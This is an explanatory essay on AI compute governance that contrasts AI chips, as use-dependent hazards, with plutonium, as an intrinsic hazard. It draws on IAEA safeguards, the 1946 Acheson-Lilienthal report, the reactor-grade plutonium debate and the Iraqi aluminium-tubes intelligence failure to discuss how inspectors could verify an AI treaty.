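# AI chips and plutonium: danger in the material versus danger in the use

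## Two kinds of danger, and why inspectors care which one they face

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would limit how states and companies build or use the most capable AI systems. Most published proposals would enforce those limits through hardware, because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators. Inspectors can count chips, whereas software and data can be copied freely. Nuclear arms control is the obvious model because it also relies on accounting for a scarce physical input, fissile material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, whereas AI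 is a general-purpose one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) records this objection in a review of 43 works.

Suppose an inspector opens a warehouse and finds a few kilograms of undeclared plutonium. Nearly every state has promised to report the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), so in most countries the find is already a breach. It would be alarming even without that promise, because plutonium has few peaceful uses, none of which would put it in a warehouse, and obtaining it is most of the hard work of making a bomb. The inspector can therefore raise the alarm before questioning anyone, and a plausible explanation from the owner would not make the plutonium any less dangerous.

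Now suppose the same warehouse holds a rack of undeclared GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator. The inspector can read the model number, count the chips and calculate the most arithmetic they could do in a day. If the agreement requires owners to register such chips, she has found a violation. But she cannot tell whether the rack has been rendering a film, simulating a protein, answering questions for a chatbot or helping to train a forbidden model. That depends on the workload, the program and data the chips are processing, which may change from day to day.

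Finding an undeclared rack of AI chips would not be especially strange either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures facilities in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, cooled by the type of packaged air-conditioning unit found on 43% of commercial buildings in the United States. The same paper cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Some 1.1 million of the remainder are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. An undeclared rack might be part of a secret weapons programme, but it might equally belong to an animation studio that never filed a declaration.

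Plutonium is an intrinsic hazard: its danger comes from the material itself and how much of it there is, and few further steps are needed to cause harm. GPUs are a use-dependent hazard because their danger comes only from what someone makes them do, so one rack can be harmful while an identical rack is harmless.

The difference is one of degree. Whoever holds plutonium still needs a weapon design, explosives and people who can machine the metal to make a bomb. A hundred thousand of the fastest AI chips, wired together in one building, have far fewer innocent explanations than a single rack does. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, fall somewhere in the middle. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that the same types of centrifuge can produce fuel for a power station or, if the operator runs them for longer and connects them differently, material for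 a bomb.

### Four questions

Four questions help to place an object between the two extremes.

Possessing an item is strong evidence of a violation only if innocent parties rarely own it. Suppose every violator must own the item. If one in a thousand innocent parties also owns it, finding it multiplies the odds of a violation by a thousand, but if half of them own it, finding it only doubles the odds. Plutonium is close to the first case. Well over half of innocent data-centre operators own GPUs, so finding GPUs less than doubles the odds.

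Inspectors care how many steps separate having an item from causing harm with it, because each step takes time, money and skilled people and gives them another chance to notice. A chip owner who wants a dangerous AI system still needs data, software, electricity, engineers and usually many more chips, and then someone has to use the finished system to cause harm.

Nuclear inspectors already consider how long a switch from permitted to prohibited use would take. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The corresponding property of chips is fungibility, meaning that the same chip can move from one kind of work to another with little cost or delay. Loading a different program onto a GPU can take minutes, so an inspector who sees it doing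 permitted work one day learns little about how it will be used the next.

An instrument may be able to detect a change in use from outside if something physical changes with it. Otherwise, the inspector needs access to software, records or people.

Centrifuges that make weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance. Baker sees "no obvious analogues" in AI. A chip used to train a forbidden model leaves no such particles for inspectors to collect.

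### What an accelerator does

An ordinary central processor works through a varied list of instructions, largely one after another. An accelerator contains thousands of small arithmetic units that all perform the same simple operation at the same time. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes AI calculations as "identical, predictable, independent" and says accelerators outperform central processors on such work by tens or even thousands of times.

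The simple thing is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Repeated along a row of numbers, it gives a weighted sum:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Most heavy computing needs many such sums. Applying a table of weights with a thousand rows and a thousand columns to a thousand inputs takes a million multiplications and almost as many additions. No row's sum depends on another's, so the chip can work on all thousand sums at once.

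Very different tasks reduce to this pattern. A computer game stores its scenery as triangles, and when the player turns, the chip multiplies the coordinates of every corner by the same small table of numbers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and computes the next temperature in each box largely from weighted sums of the present values in that box and its neighbors. In a neural network, the design behind current AI systems, the inputs *x* are numbers that represent a text or an image, and the weights *w* are the model's parameters, which hold what it has learned. GPUs were first built for graphics, and researchers began using them for AI around 2010 to 2012, according to Sastry and colleagues. The change required no new kind of arithmetic.

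Chips suited to AI are not always suited to other work. CSET notes that AI chips save transistors by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, but many physical simulations need more precision. A designer can therefore make a chip better at one kind of work, which makes other work slower or more expensive but rarely impossible.

Within AI, the distinction that matters most for agreements is between training and inference. Training is the computation that produces or changes a model by adjusting its parameters. Inference is running a finished model to get answers from it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide a training step into three phases:

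1. In the forward pass, data go through the network and an output comes out.
2. In the backward pass, the chip works out for each parameter how a small change in it would have altered the error.
3. In the optimizer update, the chip adjusts the parameters. In the simplest version, each parameter *w* becomes *w* − η*g*, where *g* is the slope found in the backward pass and η is a small step size.

Inference uses only the forward pass. The backward pass and the update used in training are also mostly multiplication and addition, so a chip that can train a model can also run one. The same rack could serve a chatbot during the day and then train its successor overnight.

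Training and inference differ more in how they use groups of chips than in the single chips they use. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of connected accelerators for weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results constantly. Shavit notes that inference needs far less traffic between chips. The wiring of a cluster is therefore some evidence of its purpose, though a cluster built for training can also do inference.

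Treaty drafters like to distinguish training from inference because new capabilities have mainly come from training. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this distinction "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as developers get more out of models by using more computation for each answer or by adapting existing models cheaply.

While a program runs, the pattern of current a GPU draws depends on which of these jobs it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five non-AI workloads (one of them an idle chip). Using only these traces, their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The optimizer update was the clearest sign, because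 it draws power in a distinctive pattern.

Ansari holds that power monitoring alone cannot tell AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The apparent conflict with this experiment comes mostly from a difference in instruments. Ansari's claim is chiefly about the electricity consumption of a whole facility, which is large and steady in all four cases, while the probe took ten million readings a second from one chip. The experiment seems good evidence that the kind of work a chip does leaves a physical trace, at least on that one device and with an instrument already attached. It does not help the inspector in the warehouse, whose rack may be switched off, because the trace ends with the program and the chip keeps no record of it.

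The amount of work a chip does is harder to measure than the kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) finds no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements, because a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have tuned it.

### Verification and hardware markers

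In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as any tool or procedure that makes one party to an agreement more confident that the others are complying, usually because it would reveal a violation. The verifier is the body or state that does the checking. An agreement might cap the computation used for any one model, or require certain safety tests before a company releases a powerful system.

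Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into two parts. The first is to check that a party has described its declared uses accurately and that those uses comply with the rules. The second is to check that there are no large undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Counting hardware helps a good deal with hidden data centres, because their chips have to come from somewhere. It helps much less inside a known data centre, where every chip may be accounted for and any violation may be in the software.

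Shavit writes that even when the verifier knows a facility is training a model, there is "no easily-observable difference" between training for social benefit and training for criminal misuse. Both need the same hardware, and at most the code and data differ. The power probe would correctly label both as training, but the verifier still couldn't tell them apart.

A hardware marker is any physical or technical feature, such as a device's speed, memory or design, or the number of devices present, that a rule takes as a sign of prohibited use. Markers are attractive because an inspector can read them from a label or a data sheet, and the owner does not have to reveal any code or trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart expect a verifier to begin by singling out certain chip models as "AI chips" and leaving the rest alone, as American export controls already do. Shavit likewise separates data-centre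 accelerators from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, because gaming cards exchange data with one another more slowly.

A marker can produce false alarms and misses. A false alarm occurs when a chip with the marker is doing innocent work, as data-centre GPUs often are. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to how an owner might prove that a workload is not AI. Their suggestions include moving the work to another type of chip, which gives some idea of the burden on an honest laboratory. A miss occurs when a chip without the marker does prohibited work. Shavit concedes that his scheme could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size, because they could use unmonitored chips, including less efficient non-specialised ones. He also concedes that consumer GPUs can run a dangerous model once someone else has trained it. Lowering the chip-speed threshold would catch more violators,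 but also more innocent users such as film studios and weather offices.

For that reason Shavit uses the marker only to decide which chips to watch. In his account, whether a training run broke the rules depends only on the code that was run. His design therefore has each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, which an inspector can later compare with the owner's training records.

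## Plutonium: what makes a material dangerous in itself

Plutonium is the standard example of an intrinsic hazard. Scarr (2025), in *Plutonium—the 'forever' radiotoxic weapons-proliferation risk in nuclear reactor spent fuel*, names toxicity and weapons proliferation as its principal hazards. The toxicity comes mostly from radioactivity. Most of the radiation plutonium gives off cannot get through skin, but plutonium dust in the lungs can irradiate the tissue around it for decades. A sealed container removes most of that danger, but a government or a thief could still open it and use the plutonium to make a bomb. Only this weapons risk matters for the comparison with AI chips.

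### Critical mass

A plutonium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which may go on to split other nuclei or may escape through the surface of the metal. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes. If one nucleus splits at the start, the number of splits in the *n*th generation is, on average,

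kⁿ

If *k* is 0.9, the reaction has practically died out after a hundred generations, but if *k* is 1.1, the hundredth generation contains about 14,000 splits and the number is still growing.

In a small lump, most neutrons escape, so *k* stays below 1. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a larger share of the neutrons hit a nucleus before escaping. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1. It depends on how the metal is arranged and which isotopes (atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons) it contains.

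Plutonium's danger comes from the material itself, not from anything like a program or a setting. Its owner cannot change how likely a given neutron is to split a given nucleus, and that likelihood is the same in a power station, a laboratory or a warhead. The owner of a GPU, by contrast, decides what it computes. A careful owner of plutonium can store it in small pieces, well apart, but this does not change the material, and the next owner may be less careful.

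A nuclear reactor also needs a chain reaction, which its operators hold at *k* = 1, so the same property makes plutonium useful both as fuel and in a bomb. An intrinsic hazard can therefore have peaceful uses. The hazard is intrinsic because peaceful use does not remove the dangerous property. Only a change in the nuclei could do that, and people have argued for eighty years over whether some mixture of plutonium isotopes would be safe to distribute.

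### Amounts and times

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, bases its working rules on this physics. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of a material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% of the isotope U-235), it is 25 kg of U-235. For depleted uranium, which contains less U-235 than natural uranium, it is 20 tonnes, 2,500 times the plutonium figure.

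The IAEA warns readers not to confuse its significant quantities with critical masses, because they include an allowance for material lost in processing. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb could contain less than the 8 kg the agency sets for plutonium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA also moved to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and because the agency is short of money, its member states treat any such change as a political matter. Physics ensures that there is a threshold, but the IAEA chose the number, much as the drafters of an AI treaty would have to choose how much computing counts as dangerous.

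Plutonium containing 80% or more of the isotope Pu-238 is exempt from the 8 kg significant quantity. *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives*, a 1997 US Department of Energy text, explains that nearly pure Pu-238 produces so much heat that a weapon made from it would not be stable. Space agencies want Pu-238 for the same heat, which can power a probe too far from the Sun for solar panels. The exemption depends on the metal's composition and not on its owner, so a space agency holding 8 kg of ordinary plutonium would not be exempt.

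The IAEA also estimates how much of a material's danger depends on further work. It uses the "conversion time", which is the time needed to turn the material into the finished metal parts of a nuclear explosive.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds such as the oxide; unused fuel that mixes plutonium and uranium | 1–3 weeks |
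| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% U-235; thorium | 3–12 months |

For these figures, the IAEA assumes that all the necessary plants exist, that the state has tested its methods on substitute materials, and that every non-nuclear part of the device is ready. It also leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. Few states would meet all these conditions, so most would need a good deal longer to build a bomb.

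The assumptions are still useful. Because the IAEA supposes that everything except the nuclear material is ready, the differences between the rows depend only on the material. A shorter conversion time therefore means, roughly, that more of the danger is already in the material. Plutonium metal needs about a week of work. Plutonium in used fuel takes longer, because someone must first separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste, behind heavy shielding. Low-enriched uranium needs more enrichment before anyone can make a weapon from it, so the IAEA classes it as "indirect use" material, while plutonium, even in used fuel, is "direct use".

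Conversion time runs until the dangerous parts are finished. A GPU can switch programs in a few minutes, but loading a program only starts the work, so counting just those minutes would wrongly make a GPU seem a more intrinsic hazard than plutonium metal. A fairer equivalent would begin with the chips in place and the code, data and engineers ready, and end with a trained model. For the largest training runs that takes weeks or months, about as long as the IAEA allows for used fuel. (Someone who already has a copy of a dangerous model could start running it much sooner, but then most of the danger was in the copy.) Conversion time also doesn't measure whether the work has other uses. Turning plutonium into weapon parts has very few, whereas the same months of computing could equally produce a translation system.

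### The hope of harmless plutonium

The idea of sorting nuclear work by its inherent danger is almost as old as the bomb. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control of atomic energy, and a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, did most of the work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous activities and leave the safe ones open to nations and private firms.

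*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* counts an activity as safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it is "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators intend. An activity is dangerous if it solves, or could solve after "subtle alterations" to the plant, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or U-235, and turning these into weapons. The dangerous activities listed are uranium mining, enrichment, running the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The consultants considered radioactive tracers for medicine and research safe, along with small research reactors and, with less confidence, certain large power reactors.

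A plant doing harmless work fails this test if a minor change would let it make bomb material. By the same standard, a large cluster of accelerators would count as dangerous whatever it was computing, because few changes are smaller than running a different program.

Large power reactors could count as safe only because the consultants believed that plutonium and U-235 could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope of the same element. This would make the material unsuitable for explosives but leave it usable as fuel. Isotopes of one element behave alike in chemical reactions, so a thief could not remove the denaturant by ordinary chemistry and would need a large and difficult separation plant. The consultants thought that a state that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

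Even on these assumptions, safe reactors would depend for their fuel on plants that the consultants classed as dangerous. They calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of a large atomic power industry would have to stay under the international authority. They also expected that the boundary between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" as techniques improve, and said that an agency that could not keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence.

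The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946, and the public discussion that followed overstated the value of denaturing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, called together twelve of its leading scientists and administrators, including Robert Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. Their statement appeared on 9 April in the Department of State's *State Department response to questions of atomic material 9 Apr 1946* (1946). They still expected denaturing to play "a helpful part", but said a system of control could not rest on it alone. They wrote that with some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible.

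They also estimated that a state without separation plants would need one to three years to build them and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. A state that already had the plants would need only months. Other countries would be unwise to count on even a year's warning unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, a chemical company executive, belonged to both groups, so the statement was more a clarification than a retreat. But it exposes a weakness in the original test. The consultants had wanted a material that would be safe whoever held it. According to the scientists' own figures, the safety of denatured plutonium depended on what else its holder had built, which nobody can learn by examining the plutonium.

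### Reactor-grade plutonium

The same hope persisted in the debate over plutonium from ordinary power stations. This plutonium contains a lot of Pu-240, an isotope that weapon designers prefer to avoid. In American usage, weapon-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% Pu-240, and plutonium now counts as reactor-grade at 19% or more. Most civil plutonium is reactor-grade. If it were useless for bombs, governments could let companies extract it from used fuel and trade it without much worry.

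American officials could counter that idea with a 1962 test in Nevada, in which the United States exploded a device containing what it called reactor-grade plutonium, supplied by Britain. The government declassified this fact in 1977 and released more information in 1994. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons. Together with other test data and the department's ability to predict results, it showed that weapons "can be constructed with reactor-grade plutonium".

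The plutonium used in the 1962 test may not have been reactor-grade by today's definition. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* explains that "reactor-grade" then meant anything above 7% Pu-240. In the 1970s, American officials introduced a middle category, "fuel-grade", which raised the lower limit of reactor-grade to 19%. The United States has never disclosed the composition of the test material, but the Australian office mentions suggestions that it was fuel-grade, probably nearer the weapon-grade end. If so, the test provides little direct evidence about the plutonium in a modern power station's used fuel.

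There is also evidence beyond that one explosion. In *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium*, Mark (1993) examined whether terrorists, or a state on the threshold of making nuclear weapons, could use plutonium from the most common type of power reactor. J. Carson Mark had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1947 to 1973. According to his assessment, quoted by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (2024), a campaign group, even the least successful outcome, a "fizzle", would cause very heavy damage out to a third or a half of a mile, compared with about a mile for the bombs dropped on Japan. That is between a ninth and a quarter of the area, which would still take in the centre of a city.

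A military that wants a dependable arsenal has good reason to reject reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy says the United States did not use it in weapons because it is much more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, which would have required expensive remote-handling plants and raised concerns about radiation exposure among service personnel. But a military's decision to reject a material is poor evidence that the material is safe. If the worst that can go wrong for a bomb-maker is a smaller nuclear explosion, the material can still be used to make a nuclear bomb.

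Some specialists think the danger is exaggerated. In The Science Council's *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium*, George Stanford, an American reactor physicist, called the widespread apprehension "overblown" and traced it partly to Mark's article and the 1962 test. He was defending a 2006 American plan for recycling used fuel, under which the plutonium would always stay mixed with other elements and so be useless for weapons "without further processing". That qualification concedes that the plutonium could be made usable, so the two sides really disagreed about how long this would take. For unused fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium, the IAEA estimates that the processing takes one to three weeks, provided everything else is ready. Stanford's mixtures would have contained other elements and might have taken longer.

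The IAEA treats all grades of plutonium alike. Its former head Hans Blix, quoted by WISE International, said the agency considered plutonium of any isotopic composition usable in a nuclear explosive unless it contained more than 80% Pu-238. The Australian office accepts that a reactor-grade bomb is possible in theory but calls the uniform treatment a "policy position". It also argues that the long debate over reactor-grade plutonium has distracted attention from the small stocks that are close to weapon-grade, which any bomb-maker would prefer and which deserve stricter inspection.

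Mark's argument gives good reason to treat no ordinary grade of plutonium as harmless, and the doubts about the 1962 material do not weaken it. Yet some grades are more attractive for weapons than others, so intrinsic hazard varies even among plutonium stocks. The IAEA's single rule does not distinguish between grades, which makes it simple to apply and leaves owners no room to argue that their own plutonium is harmless.

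### Are there hard lines?

Writers on AI often treat the nuclear case as much simpler than this. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use" and that AI has none. They say that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium, and that these two processes "have no peaceful purpose". With AI, the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

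As a statement about reprocessing, this is wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021) listed six countries that reprocessed used fuel to recover material for new fuel: China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom. One may doubt that the practice makes economic sense, but it is a peaceful purpose. China has since finished a demonstration plant for mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, according to Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*. (A breeder is a reactor designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes.)

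Even plutonium made for weapons can, in principle, become fuel. On 22 June 2026 the US Department of Energy named five companies for advanced negotiations over weapon-grade plutonium from dismantled warheads (Clarke 2026, *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*). The department has said that about 20 tons are available. The policy goes back to a May 2025 executive order intended partly to supply electricity to AI data centres (CSIS, *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*). Senator Ed Markey, who opposes the transfers, wrote that the United States had avoided the commercial use of plutonium for five decades. He and two colleagues also considered it contradictory to discourage other countries from reprocessing while encouraging it at home.

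In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes the idea of hard lines more generally. In the essay, published on a website of RWTH Aachen University, she does not name Klyman and Piliero, but she takes up the same argument and replies that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line was. States negotiated the thresholds between harmful and beneficial uses, which were not inherent in the technology. They settled on the instruments they could agree to, even when these were not the most reliable.

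The first of China's pair of breeder reactors runs on Russian fuel, and an industry source told Zhang that the second does too. Because the fuel and technology are Russian, the supply terms forbid China to use the reactors' products for military purposes. The Australian office notes that breeders can produce plutonium of weapon-grade composition, so this plutonium is peaceful because of an agreement between two governments. China may later switch to domestic fuel, which would presumably remove part of the basis for the restriction, though the plutonium itself might be much the same.

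The line between safe and dangerous activities has also moved a long way since 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed uranium mining and enrichment as too dangerous for any nation to run by itself. Many countries now mine uranium and several enrich it, usually with international inspectors monitoring the enrichment. The line moved because governments rejected the international authority the report proposed and later accepted a weaker bargain, not because a physical discovery made uranium mines safer.

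Röhrlich has the stronger argument on the history. The line was negotiated, but states could not have put it just anywhere. Negotiators had some large natural gaps to work with. Extracting plutonium from used fuel takes special plants and puts its owner weeks, rather than months, from having weapon parts. A power industry can also manage without extraction, as Klyman and Piliero rightly say: nearly fifty countries have nuclear energy arrangements with the United States, which aim to have partners forgo such steps. Demand for plutonium fuel is weak even where the plutonium already exists. An expert's article in Scientific American reported that the United Kingdom had decided to dispose of its whole civil stockpile, 140 tonnes, as waste because nobody wanted it as fuel.

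A weaker version of the hard-lines claim therefore holds. Nuclear technology has a few places where a line hinders peaceful users fairly little and a bomb-maker a great deal. States still had to agree to draw the line there, and they can agree to move it. But they cannot change the physics of the chain reaction, so 8 kg of separated plutonium remains bomb material wherever a treaty draws the line.

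### The four questions

Plutonium has more peaceful use than its reputation suggests, but that use is narrow. According to the Australian office's figures, the IAEA had about 586 tonnes under inspection at the end of 1996, nine-tenths of it in used fuel. Operators had separated about 54 tonnes that they had not yet put back into reactors. This came to about 6,700 significant quantities, all subject to peaceful-use commitments. Finding plutonium is therefore evidence of a violation in an undeclared warehouse, but not at a declared fuel plant in Japan.

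The number of steps needed to turn plutonium into a bomb depends on its form. Weapon-grade metal must be shaped and built into a device. Plutonium in used fuel must also be chemically separated first, which is a substantial industrial job. Since plutonium alone is not enough for a bomb, "dangerous in itself" is a slight exaggeration. More exactly, no legitimate owner can remove the part of the danger that comes from the material while keeping it useful as fuel.

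Switching plutonium to weapons use takes about a week if it is metal and a few months if it is in used fuel. That is fast by the standards of diplomacy but slow compared with changing the program a chip runs, and people cannot do the work unknowingly.

Turning plutonium fuel into a weapon involves physical changes. Someone has to take the plutonium out of a fuel assembly, convert it chemically and shape the metal, and an inspector with access could see or measure a difference at each stage. Plutonium that is already weapon-grade metal is an exception. When the United States declared some of its stock surplus and later offered it to reactor companies, the intended use changed first, on paper, while the metal stayed the same. An inspector could measure the composition and weight of a piece, but would need the paperwork to learn whether its owner now regarded it as a weapon component, waste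 or fuel.

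## Iraq's aluminium tubes: nuclear equipment whose purpose could not be read from the metal

Nuclear controls also cover a good deal of ordinary industrial equipment. A state that wants to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium needs machine tools, strong alloys and magnets, and so do many firms that have nothing to do with bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments that export such goods, therefore keeps two lists.

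The first list, the trigger list, covers nuclear material, reactors, enrichment plants and other items "especially designed or prepared for nuclear use", according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?*. Exporting any of these items triggers safeguards, meaning inspection by the IAEA. The second list covers dual-use items, which could make a major contribution to a weapons programme but, in the Group's words, "have non-nuclear uses as well, for example in industry". VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* dates this list of some 65 items to a revision of 1992–93. The Gulf War of 1991 had just exposed a large Iraqi weapons programme that relied heavily on imported equipment.

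A finished rotor for a uranium centrifuge is on the trigger list. A plain tube of high-strength aluminium that could be machined into a rotor is on the dual-use list if it is more than 75 mm across. Before licensing the sale of such a tube, a government has to ask who is buying it and what for, because the tube is the same whether or not it will become a rotor. Dual-use items are use-dependent hazards, and the alloy and the 75 mm limit are hardware markers. Officials can use these markers to identify which sales to ask about, but not to determine what the buyer will do with the tube.

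### An order for 60,000 tubes

In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong, The New York Times later reported. That June, Jordanian authorities seized a first shipment of about 2,000. Iraq's purchasing agent tried to get them back by claiming they were for race-car parts in Lebanon, according to a passage published by National Review. The order violated United Nations sanctions, which forbade Iraq to import such tubes for any purpose. The American agencies disagreed about why Iraq had placed it.

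The tubes were made of an aluminium alloy called 7075-T6 and were 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. The CIA believed that Iraq would make them into centrifuge rotors. A rotor is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in U-235. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, thought the tubes were more likely to be bodies for the Nasser 81, an artillery rocket that Iraq had copied from the Medusa, an Italian aircraft rocket.

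Rotors and rocket bodies both need a light tube that will not burst. Spinning stretches the wall of a rotor, and the pressure of burning propellant stretches the wall of a rocket. For a thin tube, the stress in the wall is roughly

rotor: ρv²  rocket: pr/t

where ρ is the density of the metal, *v* the speed at which the wall moves, *p* the pressure inside, *r* the radius and *t* the thickness of the wall. At 90,000 revolutions per minute, a plausible working speed for a rotor of this size, the wall would move at about 380 metres per second, which is faster than sound. Few cheap metals are both light and strong enough for that, and 7075-T6 is one of them. It is also a common choice for small rockets.

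Wall thickness appears only in the rocket formula. A thicker wall lowers the stress in a rocket, but in a rotor it adds as much load as strength, and the extra weight strains the bearings. The Energy Department's analysts pointed out that the tubes' walls, at 3.3 mm, were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. This was only weak evidence for rockets, because Iraq could have machined the walls down. Army specialists also thought the walls were too thick for a rocket.

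Most other features of the order had two explanations as well.

| Feature | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Iraq had declared the same alloy in its rockets in 1996 |
| Inner diameter of 74.4 mm | Close to an early rotor design by the engineer Gernot Zippe | The same as in the Nasser 81 |
| Very small permitted errors in size | Rotors need precise balance | Inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision when copying a design |
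| Pressure tests | They put about as much stress on the wall as spinning would | Rocket makers routinely test bodies this way |
| Secret purchasing | Iraq had bought nuclear equipment this way before | Sanctions also forced Iraq to hide purchases of rocket parts |

The agencies had sample tubes they could test. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, described the results in its *Case Study* in March 2005. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that centrifuges made from tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. A centrifuge that Iraq had built before 1991, with German help and a carbon-fibre rotor, could do four to five times as much enrichment work.

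The CIA also hired contractors to test the tubes by spinning them. Their first findings, in January 2003, suggested that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges. The CIA objected to the method, the contractors issued a correction, and the CIA then concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department was not persuaded. A clear failure might have ruled out centrifuges, but even a clear success would not have shown that the tubes weren't meant for rockets. All the agencies already agreed that someone could make centrifuges from the tubes, and many analysts seem to have treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to do so.

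### How most of the agencies got it wrong

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich uranium. President George W. Bush and senior officials publicly described the tubes as key centrifuge components, according to the nuclear analyst David Albright (2003). The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes.

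The WMD Commission concluded that the tubes were "a precise fit" for Iraq's rockets and that the agencies should have recognised this at the time. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center had judged the tubes poor material for rockets, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. In early September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa. The agency refused because it had already decided what the tubes were for.

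The Senate Intelligence Committee had investigated the same failure in 2004 and concluded that information available before the war indicated a rocket programme. It called the army centre's work a "serious lapse", and the commission agreed.

The commission regarded the question as largely technical, with facts that the agencies knew or could have found out. That is fair, but the decisive technical fact was that the tubes' measurements matched those of an Iraqi rocket. Even careful measurement of a seized tube would not reveal the match to an analyst who lacked the rocket's measurements.

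The CIA's analysts mostly asked how well the tubes suited a centrifuge. They should also have asked how likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes if it was making rockets, and how likely if it was making centrifuges. A state making Nasser 81 rockets would order exactly this alloy and size. A state making centrifuges could have chosen among many sizes, and Iraq already had the drawings for a better centrifuge. If the tubes were for centrifuges, their match with the rocket would be a coincidence or a deliberate disguise.

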